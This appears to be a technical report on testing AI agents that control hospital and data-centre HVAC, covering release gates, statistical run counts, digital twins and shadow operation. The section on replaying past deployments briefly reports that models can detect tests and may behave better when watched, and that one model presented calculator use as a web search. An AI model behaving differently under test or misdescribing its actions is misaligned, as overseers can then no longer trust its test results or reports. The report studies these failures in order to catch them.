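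The last step is to block the release if any critical case got worse, even if the average score rose. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, discuss "negative flips", which are tasks that an older model got right and a newer one gets wrong. Suppose a candidate fixes 40 office cases in a suite of 1,000 but breaks two isolation-room cases. Its score rises by 3.8 points, but the hospital should still refuse it. Chishti and colleagues propose that the customer group its tests by risk and set a separate threshold for each group. *CASPER* (2026) also favours judging groups of related cases, because a single case is too noisy and the overall average is too coarse. Judging by group is sensible for comfort settings, but one confirmed failure in an isolation-room case is enough to block the release.

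### A proposed set of release gates

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) arrange these ideas into three gates in their May survey, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*. They call the gates tiers, but these are stages of testing, unrelated to the consequence tiers above. In Tier 0, the offline test, the candidate replays known incidents and "golden" traces, which are recorded reference runs. It must not regress in any top-priority scenario or violate a hard rule. Tier 1 adds simulation, isolated test environments and deliberate attacks, with a cap on catastrophic events of, for example, 0.1%. Tier 2 covers shadow operation and limited live use, with automatic rollback.

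Qi and colleagues also want every step logged, so that engineers can see whether a failure began when the agent read the data, made its plan or acted. The gates are an untested proposal. The survey says that many teams use very low caps, such as 0.1%, in safety-critical scenarios, but it does not name any of them. Its Tier 0 also calls for deterministic tests "where possible", but with language models such tests are often not possible.

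### Why one run is not enough

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature (unrelated to heat) controls how much. At temperature 0 it should give the same answer every time, but small rounding differences and the way servers group requests still change some answers. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation in 60,000 runs of programming agents, repeating the same 500 tasks ten times in each configuration. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between identical runs, and temperature 0 did not remove the variation.

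One of their agents solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% all five times. The last figure is the most relevant of the three to a hospital, which can't keep the best of five attempts as a programmer can, because every command affects the building.

Building agents vary too. Neubauer and colleagues cite a study in which a multi-agent system for optimising HVAC gave different recommendations from one run to the next. The software around the model may affect how much an agent varies. *ThermoLLM* compares two language-model controllers in the same simulated office, using the same model at temperature 0. Over seven runs, the validation check rejected the model's answer at 0.12 ± 0.09% of steps for one controller and 0.07 ± 0.02% for the other. Some of that spread may come from the weather, because the runs covered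 different climates and seasons.

Because an agent can't be expected to give identical answers every time, engineers can test for properties that should hold in every run. For example, if they raise the outdoor temperature in a recorded heatwave by three degrees, the agent should not reduce the cooling. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends building on such tests, but says that nobody yet has a complete framework for managing randomness across an agent's prompts, models, tools and memory.

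### How many clean runs are enough

If an agent fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that fails once in 100 runs has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of passing 20 in a row, so a supplier that relied on 20 runs would probably approve it.

After n independent runs with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The exact bound is the failure rate p at which n clean runs would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), so a bound of 1% requires 299 clean runs. The rule of three follows because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

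| Clean runs in a row | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Most published tests fall near the top of this table. *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* repeats each case three times, to limit cost. Chishti and colleagues ran each prompt three to five times. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026), a benchmark for agents that study power grids, uses ten runs. These studies aimed to measure typical performance, and so few runs may be enough for that, but they cannot show that a failure is rare. Showing that an agent meets the 0.1% cap suggested by Qi and colleagues would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

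The rule applies only if there are no failures. With one failure in 300 runs, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.6%. If a supplier discards the failed run as a glitch and starts again, the bound is no longer valid, so the hospital should ask for a record of every run.

The definition of a run also matters. An agent that acts every 15 minutes makes 96 decisions a day, so a 1% failure rate per decision means about one bad command a day. Showing that it makes fewer than one a year would take about 105,000 clean decisions. The computing might be affordable. *ThermoLLM* reports about $13 in model charges for a simulated week, or 2 cents a decision, so 105,000 decisions would cost roughly $2,100. Finding 105,000 independent cases is harder, because a year of data from one building has only 35,040 quarter-hours, and most of them are very similar to the one before. Replaying one night 300 times bounds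 the failure rate for that night only.

Comparing two versions also takes many runs. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that detecting a 10-point drop in the success rate takes about 100 runs per case. At $5 to $15 a run for a complex agent, comparing two versions on 50 cases would cost $25,000 to $75,000. The paper proposes a third verdict, "inconclusive", for tests with too few runs to decide. It also proposes stopping a test as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which cut the number of runs by 78% in its experiments, though these used shopping, customer-support and programming agents rather than building agents. The "inconclusive" verdict would be useful in building contracts, where a supplier might otherwise claim a pass from a test too small to detect a problem. Owners can also save money by matching the number of runs to the risk, with hundreds for each isolation-room case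 and a handful for the wording of a report.

### Estimating a new policy from old logs

Fixed limits are little help with update B, the retrained chiller policy, because each of its commands may look reasonable. The hospital wants to know how much energy the new policy would use and how warm the offices would get. Statisticians have a method for estimating this from the old controller's logs, called off-policy evaluation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, gives the standard version, importance sampling, which can be written as

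Ĵ(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ) ] Rᵢ

Here Ĵ(π) is the estimated performance of the new policy π, and Rᵢ is the total result of the i-th recorded stretch, such as a day's energy cost. At each step t, the building was in state sₜ and the old policy π_b took action aₜ. The fraction is the new policy's probability of taking that action divided by the old policy's. If the old controller chose a low fan speed on 20% of similar occasions and the new one would choose it on 60%, each recorded choice of low speed counts three times.

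The fractions are multiplied across steps, so small differences between the policies compound. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take each recorded action, the weight after 100 steps is 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 80 million. If the ratio is 0.8, the weight is about 0.0000000002. At one step every 15 minutes, 100 steps take 25 hours, so one or two days in the log can determine almost the whole estimate.

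One partial remedy is the "per-decision" variant, which weights each hour's result only by the decisions made up to that hour. This helps in the morning but much less by the evening. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) warns that the variance of these estimates can be infinite, and favors a version that divides by the sum of the weights. It also recommends checking that the weights average about 1. If they don't, the estimate is suspect.

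Reweighting can't help with actions the old controller never took, because the log contains no record of their effects and the formula divides by zero. This is normal in buildings, where a conventional controller always does the same thing under the same conditions. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a project by DeepMind, Google and Trane that had this problem. The team had less than a year of logs from the old controller, in which many actions never changed. A model trained on them often learnt to predict from the building's state alone, without using the actions. It still scored well on the old data, but it was useless for choosing between actions. The team wrote tests based on engineering knowledge to check that the model's predictions responded sensibly when an action changed.

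Owners can make future logs more informative by letting the current controller vary its actions slightly at random. *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings* (2024) found that data with some randomness in an expert's decisions was better for training new controllers. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) addresses the resulting loss in performance, which for a streaming service means a few worse recommendations. In an office it means half a degree of discomfort, but nobody should vary the exhaust in an occupied isolation room to improve a dataset. The logs will therefore be least informative for the rooms where mistakes matter most, so engineers need a physics-based simulation for those rooms.

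### Regressions that got past the tests

In spring 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which describes updates that made its programming agent worse. In one, the company added a line to the agent's standing instructions that limited the text between actions to 25 words. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression, so the company released the change on 16 April. When users complained, engineers removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the line on 20 April.

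A 3-point drop is hard to detect. The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the drop, so if detecting a 10-point drop takes 100 runs, detecting a 3-point drop takes about 1,100. A 3-point drop is also within the variation that Bjarnason and colleagues saw between identical runs.

Another of Anthropic's changes was supposed to clear the agent's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for more than an hour. A bug caused the reasoning to be cleared again at every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and chose odd tools. The bug passed human code review, automated code review and several kinds of test, partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle. More runs of the same tests would not have found it. A building agent may have little to do for most of the night, so its test suite should include long cases with an idle period in the middle.

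Chishti and colleagues tested seven Claude models for regressions with 25 programming prompts. Database and login code stayed stable, but output for tasks that required a strict data format often changed. One model wrapped its output in an extra layer of labels. A person would ignore the labels, but a controller that requires a bare number could reject the command. A function from one model also passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change by the provider, but with so few runs, the difference could just as well have been chance.

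Customers who use a hosted model can check for unannounced changes by running the same tests on a schedule. *GardenBench* (2026) is a set of tests that costs less than $50 to run, cheap enough to repeat at the same time every day. A hospital could do the same with its own critical cases. It would detect a change only after the model was already in use, but that is better than discovering it through a problem in a patient's room.

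### Predicting behaviour by replaying past deployments

The best evidence that replay can predict behaviour comes from chatbots. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with earlier OpenAI models, removed the last reply and had a candidate model write a new one. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies and later compared the rates with those after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and four releases, but only the predictions for the last release were fixed before anyone looked at the results.

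In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), when a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For banned content, such as sexual material, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that covers only banned content. Its predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. For the last release, replay did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, but it did better in the categories that did change, which are the ones a safety test is meant to detect.

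Replay's largest error in the study by Williams and colleagues involved a model that sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live service, and estimate that without those differences the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. A building supplier should expect the same kind of error if it replays clean data on an office computer but the real agent gets late readings and dropped connections.

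Real cases are also harder than invented ones for a model to recognize as tests. This matters because models can often detect tests and may behave better when they do. One OpenAI model classified about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests, but nearly 100% of conventional test cases. This is a good reason to build a suite mainly from the building's own records and to script only the cases the records lack.

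Tests on recorded cases still cannot measure rare failures. OpenAI says that its method cannot be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. An agent that acts every 15 minutes would need almost six years to make that many decisions in one building. A supplier could pool records from many buildings, but records from a thousand offices would not show how the agent handles isolation rooms.

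### Keeping the test away from the building

In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that misconfigured tests had reached real systems, so testers need to verify that an offline test has no live connections. Williams and colleagues point out that letting an unreleased model act on live systems would defeat the purpose of the test, because it could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For their programming agents, they had another language model imitate the tools' replies. When the imitating model had access to the original records and files, a model asked to pick out the real run did no better than chance.

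One wrong setting can cause an offline test to operate real equipment. The replay tool in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* has a mock mode, which uses recorded answers, and a live mode, which carries out the original plan again on real systems. In a hospital, someone who selected live mode by mistake could rerun last winter's fan commands in occupied rooms.

Qi and colleagues recommend isolating the test's files, network and credentials. For a building, this means a test computer with no network route to the controllers and no valid passwords for them. Before each session, an engineer should use that computer to try to reach a harmless controller, such as one for the lights in an empty store room, and confirm that the attempt fails. The check takes a few minutes and needs repeating because a contractor may have reconnected a cable since the last test.

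## Simulation and digital twins

A simulation replaces the recorded readings of an offline test with equations that describe the building, so the simulated building responds to the candidate's own commands. If the candidate closes a cooling valve, the simulated room warms up, and the candidate has to make its next decision for a warmer room.

Some faults appear only in this kind of loop. Suppose the retrained chiller policy in update B reacts slightly too strongly to warm afternoons. Each command might look sensible next to a recorded temperature, but in a simulation the policy cools the offices too much, stops the chiller, lets the offices get too warm and starts the chiller again. Engineers can then count the extra compressor starts.

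Engineers can also simulate rare faults on demand. To test update C, they could run six faults, such as a stuck damper or a failed exhaust fan, in each of the twelve isolation rooms, at four times of day and in three kinds of weather. These combinations make 864 cases. No hospital would allow engineers to stage them in the real building, and at one a night they would take more than two years.

The value of passing a simulation test depends on the sim-to-real gap, which is the difference between how a version performs in simulation and in the real building.

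### BOPTEST, a standard test bed

Researchers have usually tested each new controller on a different building with different measures of success, which makes their results hard to compare. The Building Optimization Testing Framework (BOPTEST) lets researchers test controllers on the same simulated buildings. According to *Evaluation methodology of Model Predictive Controllers for building's energy systems* (2025), it consists of a standard set of test cases with building emulators (detailed simulations), a run-time environment that connects the controller to an emulator, and common performance calculations. At each step, the controller reads the simulated sensors and sends its commands, and then the emulator moves forward in time.

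The emulators use Modelica, a language for describing physical systems as equations. Each one includes baseline controls. According to *Benchmarking Model Predictive Control Algorithms in Building Optimization Testing Framework (BOPTEST)* (2023), the controller under test can overwrite these controls at the supervisory level or inside the local loops. Engineers can therefore test an agent that only writes setpoints while the simulated local controllers run as usual, and then test it commanding the valves directly.

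The cases also vary in difficulty. *Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2024) uses three of them, from a heat-pump system with a single input to a building with five zones and several inputs. A supplier could run every new version on the same three cases and compare it with last year's version. But no standard building will closely match a hospital's isolation rooms. The supplier would have good reason to reject a candidate that does badly in BOPTEST, but could infer little from a good result about whether air will leak from room 7.

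### How a digital twin differs

A digital twin uses live data to track one real building, unlike BOPTEST's standard buildings. Zech and colleagues value this because engineers can start a test from the building's actual condition. If one chiller is under repair on a hot day, for example, they could copy that situation into the twin and see what the candidate would do over the next six hours.

Live data keep a digital twin's state accurate, meaning its present temperatures, flows and valve positions, but do not necessarily correct its parameters, such as how much heat a room can absorb. A twin with the wrong heat capacity can show the right temperature all year, because each new reading corrects the simulated temperature. The error becomes obvious only when the twin is used to predict something unusual, such as a cooling failure.

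### A data hall with the wrong heat capacity

Suppose the servers in a data hall give off 100 kW of heat, and the room and its contents absorb 5 megajoules for each degree they warm (5 MJ/K). The servers overheat and shut down if the room warms by 8 degrees. If the cooling stops, the time until shutdown is

t = C × ΔT / P

where C is the heat capacity, ΔT is the temperature margin and P is the heat load. This gives 5,000,000 × 8 / 100,000 = 400 seconds. A candidate that needs 300 seconds to notice the failure, rule out a false alarm and start the standby cooling passes in simulation with 100 seconds to spare.

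If the true heat capacity is 30% lower, at 3.5 MJ/K, the servers shut down after only 280 seconds, 20 seconds before the same candidate starts the standby cooling. The agent behaves identically in both cases, and the only error is the heat capacity used in the simulation.

Heat capacity is easy to get wrong because concrete floors and heavy racks absorb a lot of heat over a day but much less in five minutes. A value fitted to daily temperature records may therefore be too high for an emergency. Goldfeder and Sipple (2023), in *A Lightweight Calibrated Simulation Enabling Efficient Offline Learning for Optimal Control*, calibrated a simulator on data from a two-storey building with 127 devices. It drifted just over half a degree from the real building in six hours. That is encouraging for energy planning, but a simulator could be equally accurate for a data hall in normal operation and still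 be wrong about the first five minutes without cooling.

The candidate fails if the true capacity is more than 25% below the modelled one. Smaller errors can also make it fail when they combine. If the capacity is 15% lower than modelled and the load is 15% higher, the hall has 296 seconds, which is too few.

Engineers should therefore vary the uncertain numbers rather than use only their best estimates. If they model the heat capacity as normally distributed with a mean of 5 MJ/K and a standard deviation of 1 MJ/K, the candidate fails in about 11% of the simulated halls. If they ran the test 3,000 times at exactly 5 MJ/K, the candidate would pass every time. The rule of three would then suggest a failure rate below 0.1%, but only for the simulation, because every run would repeat any error in the estimated capacity.

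The engineers could also measure the capacity by stopping the cooling for one minute under supervision. The simulation predicts a rise of 1.2 degrees, but the real hall would warm by 1.7. The thermometer has to respond fast enough to show the difference. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) defines a sensor's time constant as the time it takes to register 63.2% of a sudden change. With a time constant of 30 seconds, the thermometer would show a rise of only about 1.0 degree after the minute, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the hall had more spare time than the simulation predicted.

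### Errors in the building's physics

*Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller* (Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues, 2024) compares simulation with reality in a 23-square-metre Swiss office. The researchers trained an agent in simulation to control the valve for the office's cooled ceiling, then let it run the real valve in the summer of 2023. The agent had to keep the room between 22 and 24 degrees during working hours.

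Their simulation treated the office like an electrical circuit, with resistors representing the walls' resistance to heat and capacitors representing the heat the walls store. They fitted four versions to two weeks of data and tested them on another week. The version they chose had a typical error of 0.33 degrees on the data used for fitting and 0.59 degrees on the test week. The most complex version had the lowest error on the fitting data, at 0.30 degrees, but did slightly worse than the chosen version on the test week, at 0.62. An owner who buys a digital twin should therefore ask for its error on data that the supplier did not use to build it.

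All four versions followed the slow changes in temperature but missed sharp peaks in the late afternoon. The researchers suspect unmeasured heat from sources such as lights and appliances. An error of half a degree is tolerable in an office, but the fast changes these models missed matter most when a data hall loses its cooling.

In simulation, the agent used 15% less energy than the best of three rule-based controllers and reduced temperature violations by 20% to 26% compared with all three. In the real office, it reduced violations by 68% compared with that best controller and used about the same energy. The simulation correctly predicted that the agent would do better, but the energy saving did not appear and the comfort improvement was much larger than predicted.

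Some of this difference may be unrelated to the simulation, because the rule-based controller ran for only six days in June, whereas the agent ran in July and August. Silvestri and colleagues adjusted for the weather by scaling each day's results according to its temperature and sunshine, so a day with half the average sunshine counted roughly double. They also excluded days when the connection failed for 2.5 hours or more.

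The building also changed during the test. In July, its operators lowered the temperature of the cooling water from 19 to 18 degrees, which raised the available cooling power from about 600 to 750 watts, a quarter more than in the old simulation. The researchers therefore trained a new agent for the rest of the summer.

Sunshine caused problems in a larger test in Madrid. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on 200 simulated heating seasons in a model of an occupied three-storey house. Every half hour, the agent chose the temperature of the heat pump's water and which underfloor heating valves to open. It then controlled the heating in the real house from 24 March to 5 April 2026.

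The agent kept most rooms comfortable, and the reported violations were brief peaks of less than 1 degree in one bathroom and dressing area. The spring sun often warmed rooms close to or past their upper limit, even when the heating valves were fully closed. The researchers say that solar gains are hard to model and that this is one of the main reasons the model differed from the house, but they do not say how much of the error it explains.

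This trial is limited evidence for simulation because it took place in mild weather. The model predicted its worst results for the coldest months, when the temperature in one bedroom would fall up to 2 degrees below its comfort range. The house also had no conventional controller for comparison, so the trial could not measure any energy saving. Manjavacas and colleagues plan longer tests in future winters.

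Zech and colleagues report less encouraging results from BOREALIS, a project that uses reinforcement learning to control heating, ventilation and lighting in a university building with irregular occupancy and incomplete sensor coverage. Early experiments in simulation looked promising, but the gap between simulation and the real building was larger than the team expected. In a second project, ELEVATE, which uses a digital twin to adjust lighting, air quality and temperature, the team found that assembling usable data from old and incompatible systems was harder than building the models.

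They give no figures for the gap and claim no formal empirical method, so it is unclear whether the BOREALIS agents missed by half a degree or by five. Their experience still carries weight because they had hoped to rely on simulation, and they consider both shadow operation and A/B tests (trying two versions side by side) unworkable for building control. They conclude that a digital twin reduces the gap but does not eliminate it.

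### Errors between the agent and the equipment

Several of the problems in Madrid would have occurred even with a perfect model of the walls and windows. Two readings that the agent used in simulation, diffuse sunlight and the temperature of the water entering the heat pump, were unavailable in the real house, so the team had to retrain its agents in simulation without them. Showers with the bathroom door open also caused jumps in humidity that the model did not account for, so the team extended it to include moisture spreading between rooms.

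The team learned what to correct in the simulation by testing in the real house, so the agent's success was partly a result of that testing. After these corrections, the agent needed no further training on site, as the paper reports.

Sending commands to the valves also caused problems. The valve relays communicated over Wi-Fi, and the metal boxes that usually house such controls can weaken the signal. If a relay lost its connection, its valve could stay in the wrong position until the next decision half an hour later. The valves also took one to two minutes to move, while the simulated ones moved instantly. A two-minute delay hardly matters for a heated floor, but it would take up almost half of the data hall's 280 seconds.

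In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of delay in a smart home. They sent the same commands to a simulator and to real lamps, and used a camera to observe the lamps instead of relying on the software's own reports. All 240 light trials passed in the simulator, but the results in the home depended on the definition of success.

| Definition of success | Failures in 240 real trials |
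|---|---|
| The command was complete when the software reported it complete | 240 |
| The camera showed the right effect at the moment of the check | 42 |
| The software reported the right state at the moment of the check | 20 |
| The lamp reached the right state once it had settled | 0 |

The study defines false clearance risk as the chance that a version fails in reality given that it passed in simulation:

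false clearance risk = P(fails in reality | passes in simulation)

The failure rate was 42/240 (17.5%) when judged by the camera, but zero when judged by the settled state. The failures the camera saw lasted less than a second and occurred only when a lamp was turning off. They would not bother anyone at home, but an agent that checks too early may resend a command or look for a nonexistent fault, and large dampers and fans take much longer than lamps to respond.

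Some status reports stayed wrong for far longer. After someone switched on a television without using the software, the software continued to report the old state for at least about 160 seconds. If a cooling unit's status were out of date for that long, the agent in the data hall would lose more than half of its available time.

Zhan and colleagues could partly predict these failures. They used failure rates from earlier trials to predict what would happen when a door sensor triggered a lamp, a combination they had not yet measured with real devices. Their predictions beat a simpler baseline in all eleven sessions. In seven of the eight sessions where they controlled the room's lighting with curtains, a table of each device's past delays did even better. A building owner could make such a table in an afternoon by timing the valves and dampers, and put the measured delays into the simulation.

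The results also depended on the equipment. At two other sites, the researchers found no errors in the reported or settled state in 200 trials, because the relays there reported a change only after the device had confirmed it. The study tested lights rather than ventilation, and tested its predictions in only one home, so its percentages do not carry over to hospitals. However, the delays it found are worth checking for in any building.

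### Digital twins as a gate for agents' decisions

Some engineers want to keep the twin running after the tests and use it to check every command. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley proposed this in *Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment* (February 2026), written for a working group at the Digital Twin Consortium, an industry body. The agent would never control equipment directly. It would propose an action, the twin would check the proposal against the building's current state and its safety rules, and only approved actions would go ahead. The twin would also record the conditions behind each decision.

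Keeping an agent's limits in the digital twin means that an update to the agent cannot remove them. An owner with fifty agents can change a rule once in the twin instead of fifty times. An engineer investigating a bad decision can also use the twin to restore the conditions in which the agent made it.

van Schalkwyk and Whiteley say that the approach already works in production, including in hospitals and buildings, but they give no results that an outsider could check. The lead author works for XMPro, which sells digital-twin software, and a disclaimer says that the opinions are not necessarily the Consortium's.

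The main objection is that a gate repeats any errors in its model. For example, if the twin of the data hall uses a heat capacity of 5 MJ/K, the gate will approve a plan to leave the cooling off for 300 seconds. The problem is worse if the agent learnt its policy in the same twin. Reinforcement learning favours actions that score well, even if they do so only because the twin's equations are wrong, and a gate built on the same equations will approve them.

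Adding a second simulator may not help much. Zhan and colleagues replayed 160 of their light trials in another simulator, which could evaluate 120 of them on the timing-sensitive checks. Its results always matched the first simulator's, and both missed failures that the camera had recorded on real lamps in 21 of those 120 trials.

The objection applies much less to fixed rules than to predictions. Checking the margin between exhaust and supply requires only subtraction, whereas predicting that a room will stay cool for the next ten minutes depends on everything the twin assumes about the room. The proposal sensibly gives explicit rules priority over learned models, but enforcing those rules does not require a digital twin. The proposal acknowledges that twins are not the only possible solution.

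Blocking a command can be dangerous too. Suppose a temperature sensor in the data hall freezes at 22 degrees. The agent detects overheating from the servers' own readings and requests more cooling, but the twin relies on the frozen sensor and blocks the request. The proposal calls for human override and a controlled return to simpler control, and that return is essential here. After the twin blocks a command, the conventional controller should take over, with the independent high-temperature alarm still working.

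A twin also needs maintenance. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe twins that begin by monitoring a building and later suggest setpoints, which the building's normal control loops apply. Once a twin can suggest or block commands, changing it can affect the equipment as much as changing the agent can, so both kinds of change belong in the same consequence tier. The owner should also recheck the twin after any change to the plant, such as the colder water in the Swiss office.

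Operators can check a twin by saving its predictions before an event and comparing them with the readings afterwards. The acceptable error depends on the decision. For the data hall, an error of 10% in heat capacity would still leave the candidate with 60 seconds to spare if everything else were right, while an error of 30% would make it fail. Until a twin has passed such checks in the conditions that matter, a failure in the twin is enough to stop a candidate, but a candidate that passes still needs further testing.

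### Faults that simulation finds well and badly

Simulation is best at finding bad decisions whose effects follow from well-understood physics. It readily shows when an agent heats and cools a room at the same time, switches a chiller on and off too often, or starts cooling so late that the offices are hot by noon. It can also show how one room's settings affect the next room.

Simulation is good for testing a candidate agent in many versions of the same building. Before the Madrid trial, Manjavacas and colleagues took an agent trained for a simulated house in Stockholm's climate and tested it on versions of the house with worse windows, leakier walls and poorer insulation. Average comfort violations stayed near 0.1 degrees in most versions and reached about 0.5 in the worst, but energy use rose in every one. Such tests help to show which defects an agent can compensate for and how much extra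 energy it uses, without damaging a real house.

Simulation is also suitable for testing equipment failures, provided that someone thinks of them. Engineers can stop a fan or freeze a sensor with one line of code. They are less likely to include a contractor swapping two sensor names or a cleaner propping open an isolation room's door for 20 minutes. Occupants in Madrid repeatedly adjusted the heating because the floor warmed up so slowly, even though the researchers had explained the delay.

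Simulation can miss brief faults even when its physics is otherwise good. For example, the containment laboratory's extract and supply fans must restart in the right order after a power cut. If the simulation advances in five-minute steps, both sets of fans start within the same step, so the wrong order looks identical to the right one. One-second steps would reveal the difference, but only if the model also includes how long each fan takes to reach full speed, which engineers have to measure on the real fans.

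## Shadow operation beside the controller in service

In shadow operation, the candidate version runs with the building's actual sensors, delays and occupants, which no simulation copies completely. The version in service keeps control, so mistakes by the candidate affect nobody, but operators also cannot observe what the candidate's commands would have done.

### How a shadow run works

In each control cycle, the software takes one set of readings and gives it to both versions. Only the version in service can write commands.

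```
every control cycle:
    data     = read_sensors()                # one snapshot for both versions
    command  = in_service.decide(data)
    write_to_building(command)               # the only line that writes

    start    = clock()
    proposal = candidate.decide(data)        # read-only login, with a time limit
    delay    = clock() - start

    log(data, command, proposal, delay,
        breaches   = check_limits(proposal, data),
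        difference = proposal - command)
```

The version in service acts first so that a slow candidate cannot delay the real command. Both versions use the same snapshot of readings, because readings taken a few seconds apart would cause some disagreements. The building automation system should refuse any command from the candidate's login, since an update could change a setting in the candidate's own software that blocks commands.

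Engineers should also check the automation system's record of who wrote each command, because status labels can be wrong. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses cooling-valve positions in hotels. During testing, the team found that 78 of 104 units reported the agent as active while the software was still withholding its commands. That error was harmless, but the opposite error, in which a unit reports shadow mode while obeying the agent, would not be.

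A candidate that remembers its own commands might order a damper to close, see in the next cycle that the damper is still open because the command was never carried out, and wrongly report it as stuck. The candidate's record of past commands should therefore contain the ones the building carried out, whichever version issued them.

Ali and colleagues use a safety limit that lets a valve move by at most 10 percentage points per cycle from the last executed command. In shadow operation, that command comes from the old controller, so the candidate agent's limited proposal always stays within 10 points of the old controller's last position, even if the agent originally proposed going from 20% to 100%. Engineers need the original proposals in the log too, because the limited ones alone would hide such large jumps.

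| What to count | How to measure it | Example of a warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Limit breaches | Proposals outside fixed limits, before any software corrects them | Exhaust of 375 cubic metres an hour with supply of 400 in an isolation room |
| Size and direction of disagreement | Typical gap between proposal and command, with increases and decreases counted separately | The candidate asks for less exhaust in nine disagreements out of ten |
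| Latency | The slowest answers as well as the average | An answer takes six minutes once a day, in a five-minute cycle |
| Missing-data behaviour | Proposals made when a reading was absent, late or frozen | The candidate treats a missing temperature as 0 degrees and turns on the heating |
| Repeated switching | Starts, stops and reversals per hour for each version | The candidate proposes 12 compressor starts an hour and the version in service makes 2 |

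Errors in each direction need separate counts because opposite errors cancel in an average, and because one direction can do more harm than the other. In an isolation room where exhaust exceeds supply by 100 cubic metres an hour, exhausting 20 more wastes a little energy, while exhausting 20 less removes a fifth of the protective margin.

### Why the room never responds to the candidate

Suppose the version in service holds a room at 22 degrees with the cooling valve 50% open. Two candidates would open it only 40% at that temperature, so the room would start to warm by 0.1 degree every five minutes. Candidate A opens the valve by another 5 percentage points for each degree above 22, so the room would settle at 24. Candidate B has a bug that makes it ignore the temperature, so the room would pass 24 after 100 minutes and keep warming.

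In shadow operation, the real room stays at 22 degrees and both candidates propose 40% in every cycle. Their logs are identical, although if they controlled the room, one would leave it two degrees warmer and the other would overheat it. A real room drifts by a few tenths of a degree, so candidate A's proposals would vary by one or two percentage points. A careful engineer might notice that candidate B's did not, but would still have no record of what either does at 24 degrees.

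The general problem is easier to see in symbols. A building's next state depends on its present state s, the command a and outside influences w, such as weather:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, wₜ)

The shadow log records what the new policy would do in states that the old policy produced, π_new(sₜᵒˡᵈ). To predict what will happen when the new policy takes control, engineers need its decisions in the states it would have produced itself, π_new(sₜⁿᵉʷ). The two sequences of states start at the same point and diverge after the first command that differs.

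The longer a command's effects last, the weaker a shadow log is as evidence about the candidate. A room's temperature reflects hours of earlier heating and cooling by the controller in service, so the log is weak evidence of how the candidate would control it. Airflow depends almost entirely on what the fans are doing now, so engineers can reject a candidate for a single proposal that would let air leak out of an isolation room.

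Shadow operation can undercount or overcount repeated switching. It misses the cycles of overcooling and restarting that a simulation can reveal, because the candidate isn't controlling the room and so never makes it too cold. The count can be too high if the old controller holds a room right at the temperature where the candidate's decision changes. The candidate will then switch with every small fluctuation, whereas in control it might have moved the room away from that temperature.

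Shadow operation can show whether the candidate reads the building's data correctly, responds in time and makes sensible individual decisions. It does not test how the candidate and the building would interact.

### Silent trials in hospitals

Medical researchers have published more about using this method, which they call a silent trial. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman et al., 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys to predict which infants had an obstruction that would need surgery. On held-back data, it scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 means ranking every obstructed kidney above every unobstructed one and 0.5 is no better than chance.

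From August to December 2020, the team ran the model on 150 new patients without showing its predictions to the clinicians. Its score fell to 0.50, and at the chosen threshold it classified every kidney as obstructed. The new patients were younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, so the team added age and side to the model, but the score rose only to 0.51.

The main cause was the image file format. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, a difference a doctor would probably not notice. When the team converted the new images to JPEGs before giving them to the model, the score rose to about 0.85. They then retrained the model on both sets of patients and ran a second silent trial on 202 more patients, in which it scored 0.91.

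Building data can change in the same way. A supplier might train an agent on 15-minute averages from an archive and then connect it to raw readings that fluctuate every few seconds. An offline test on the archive would not reveal the mismatch, because the test data would also be 15-minute averages.

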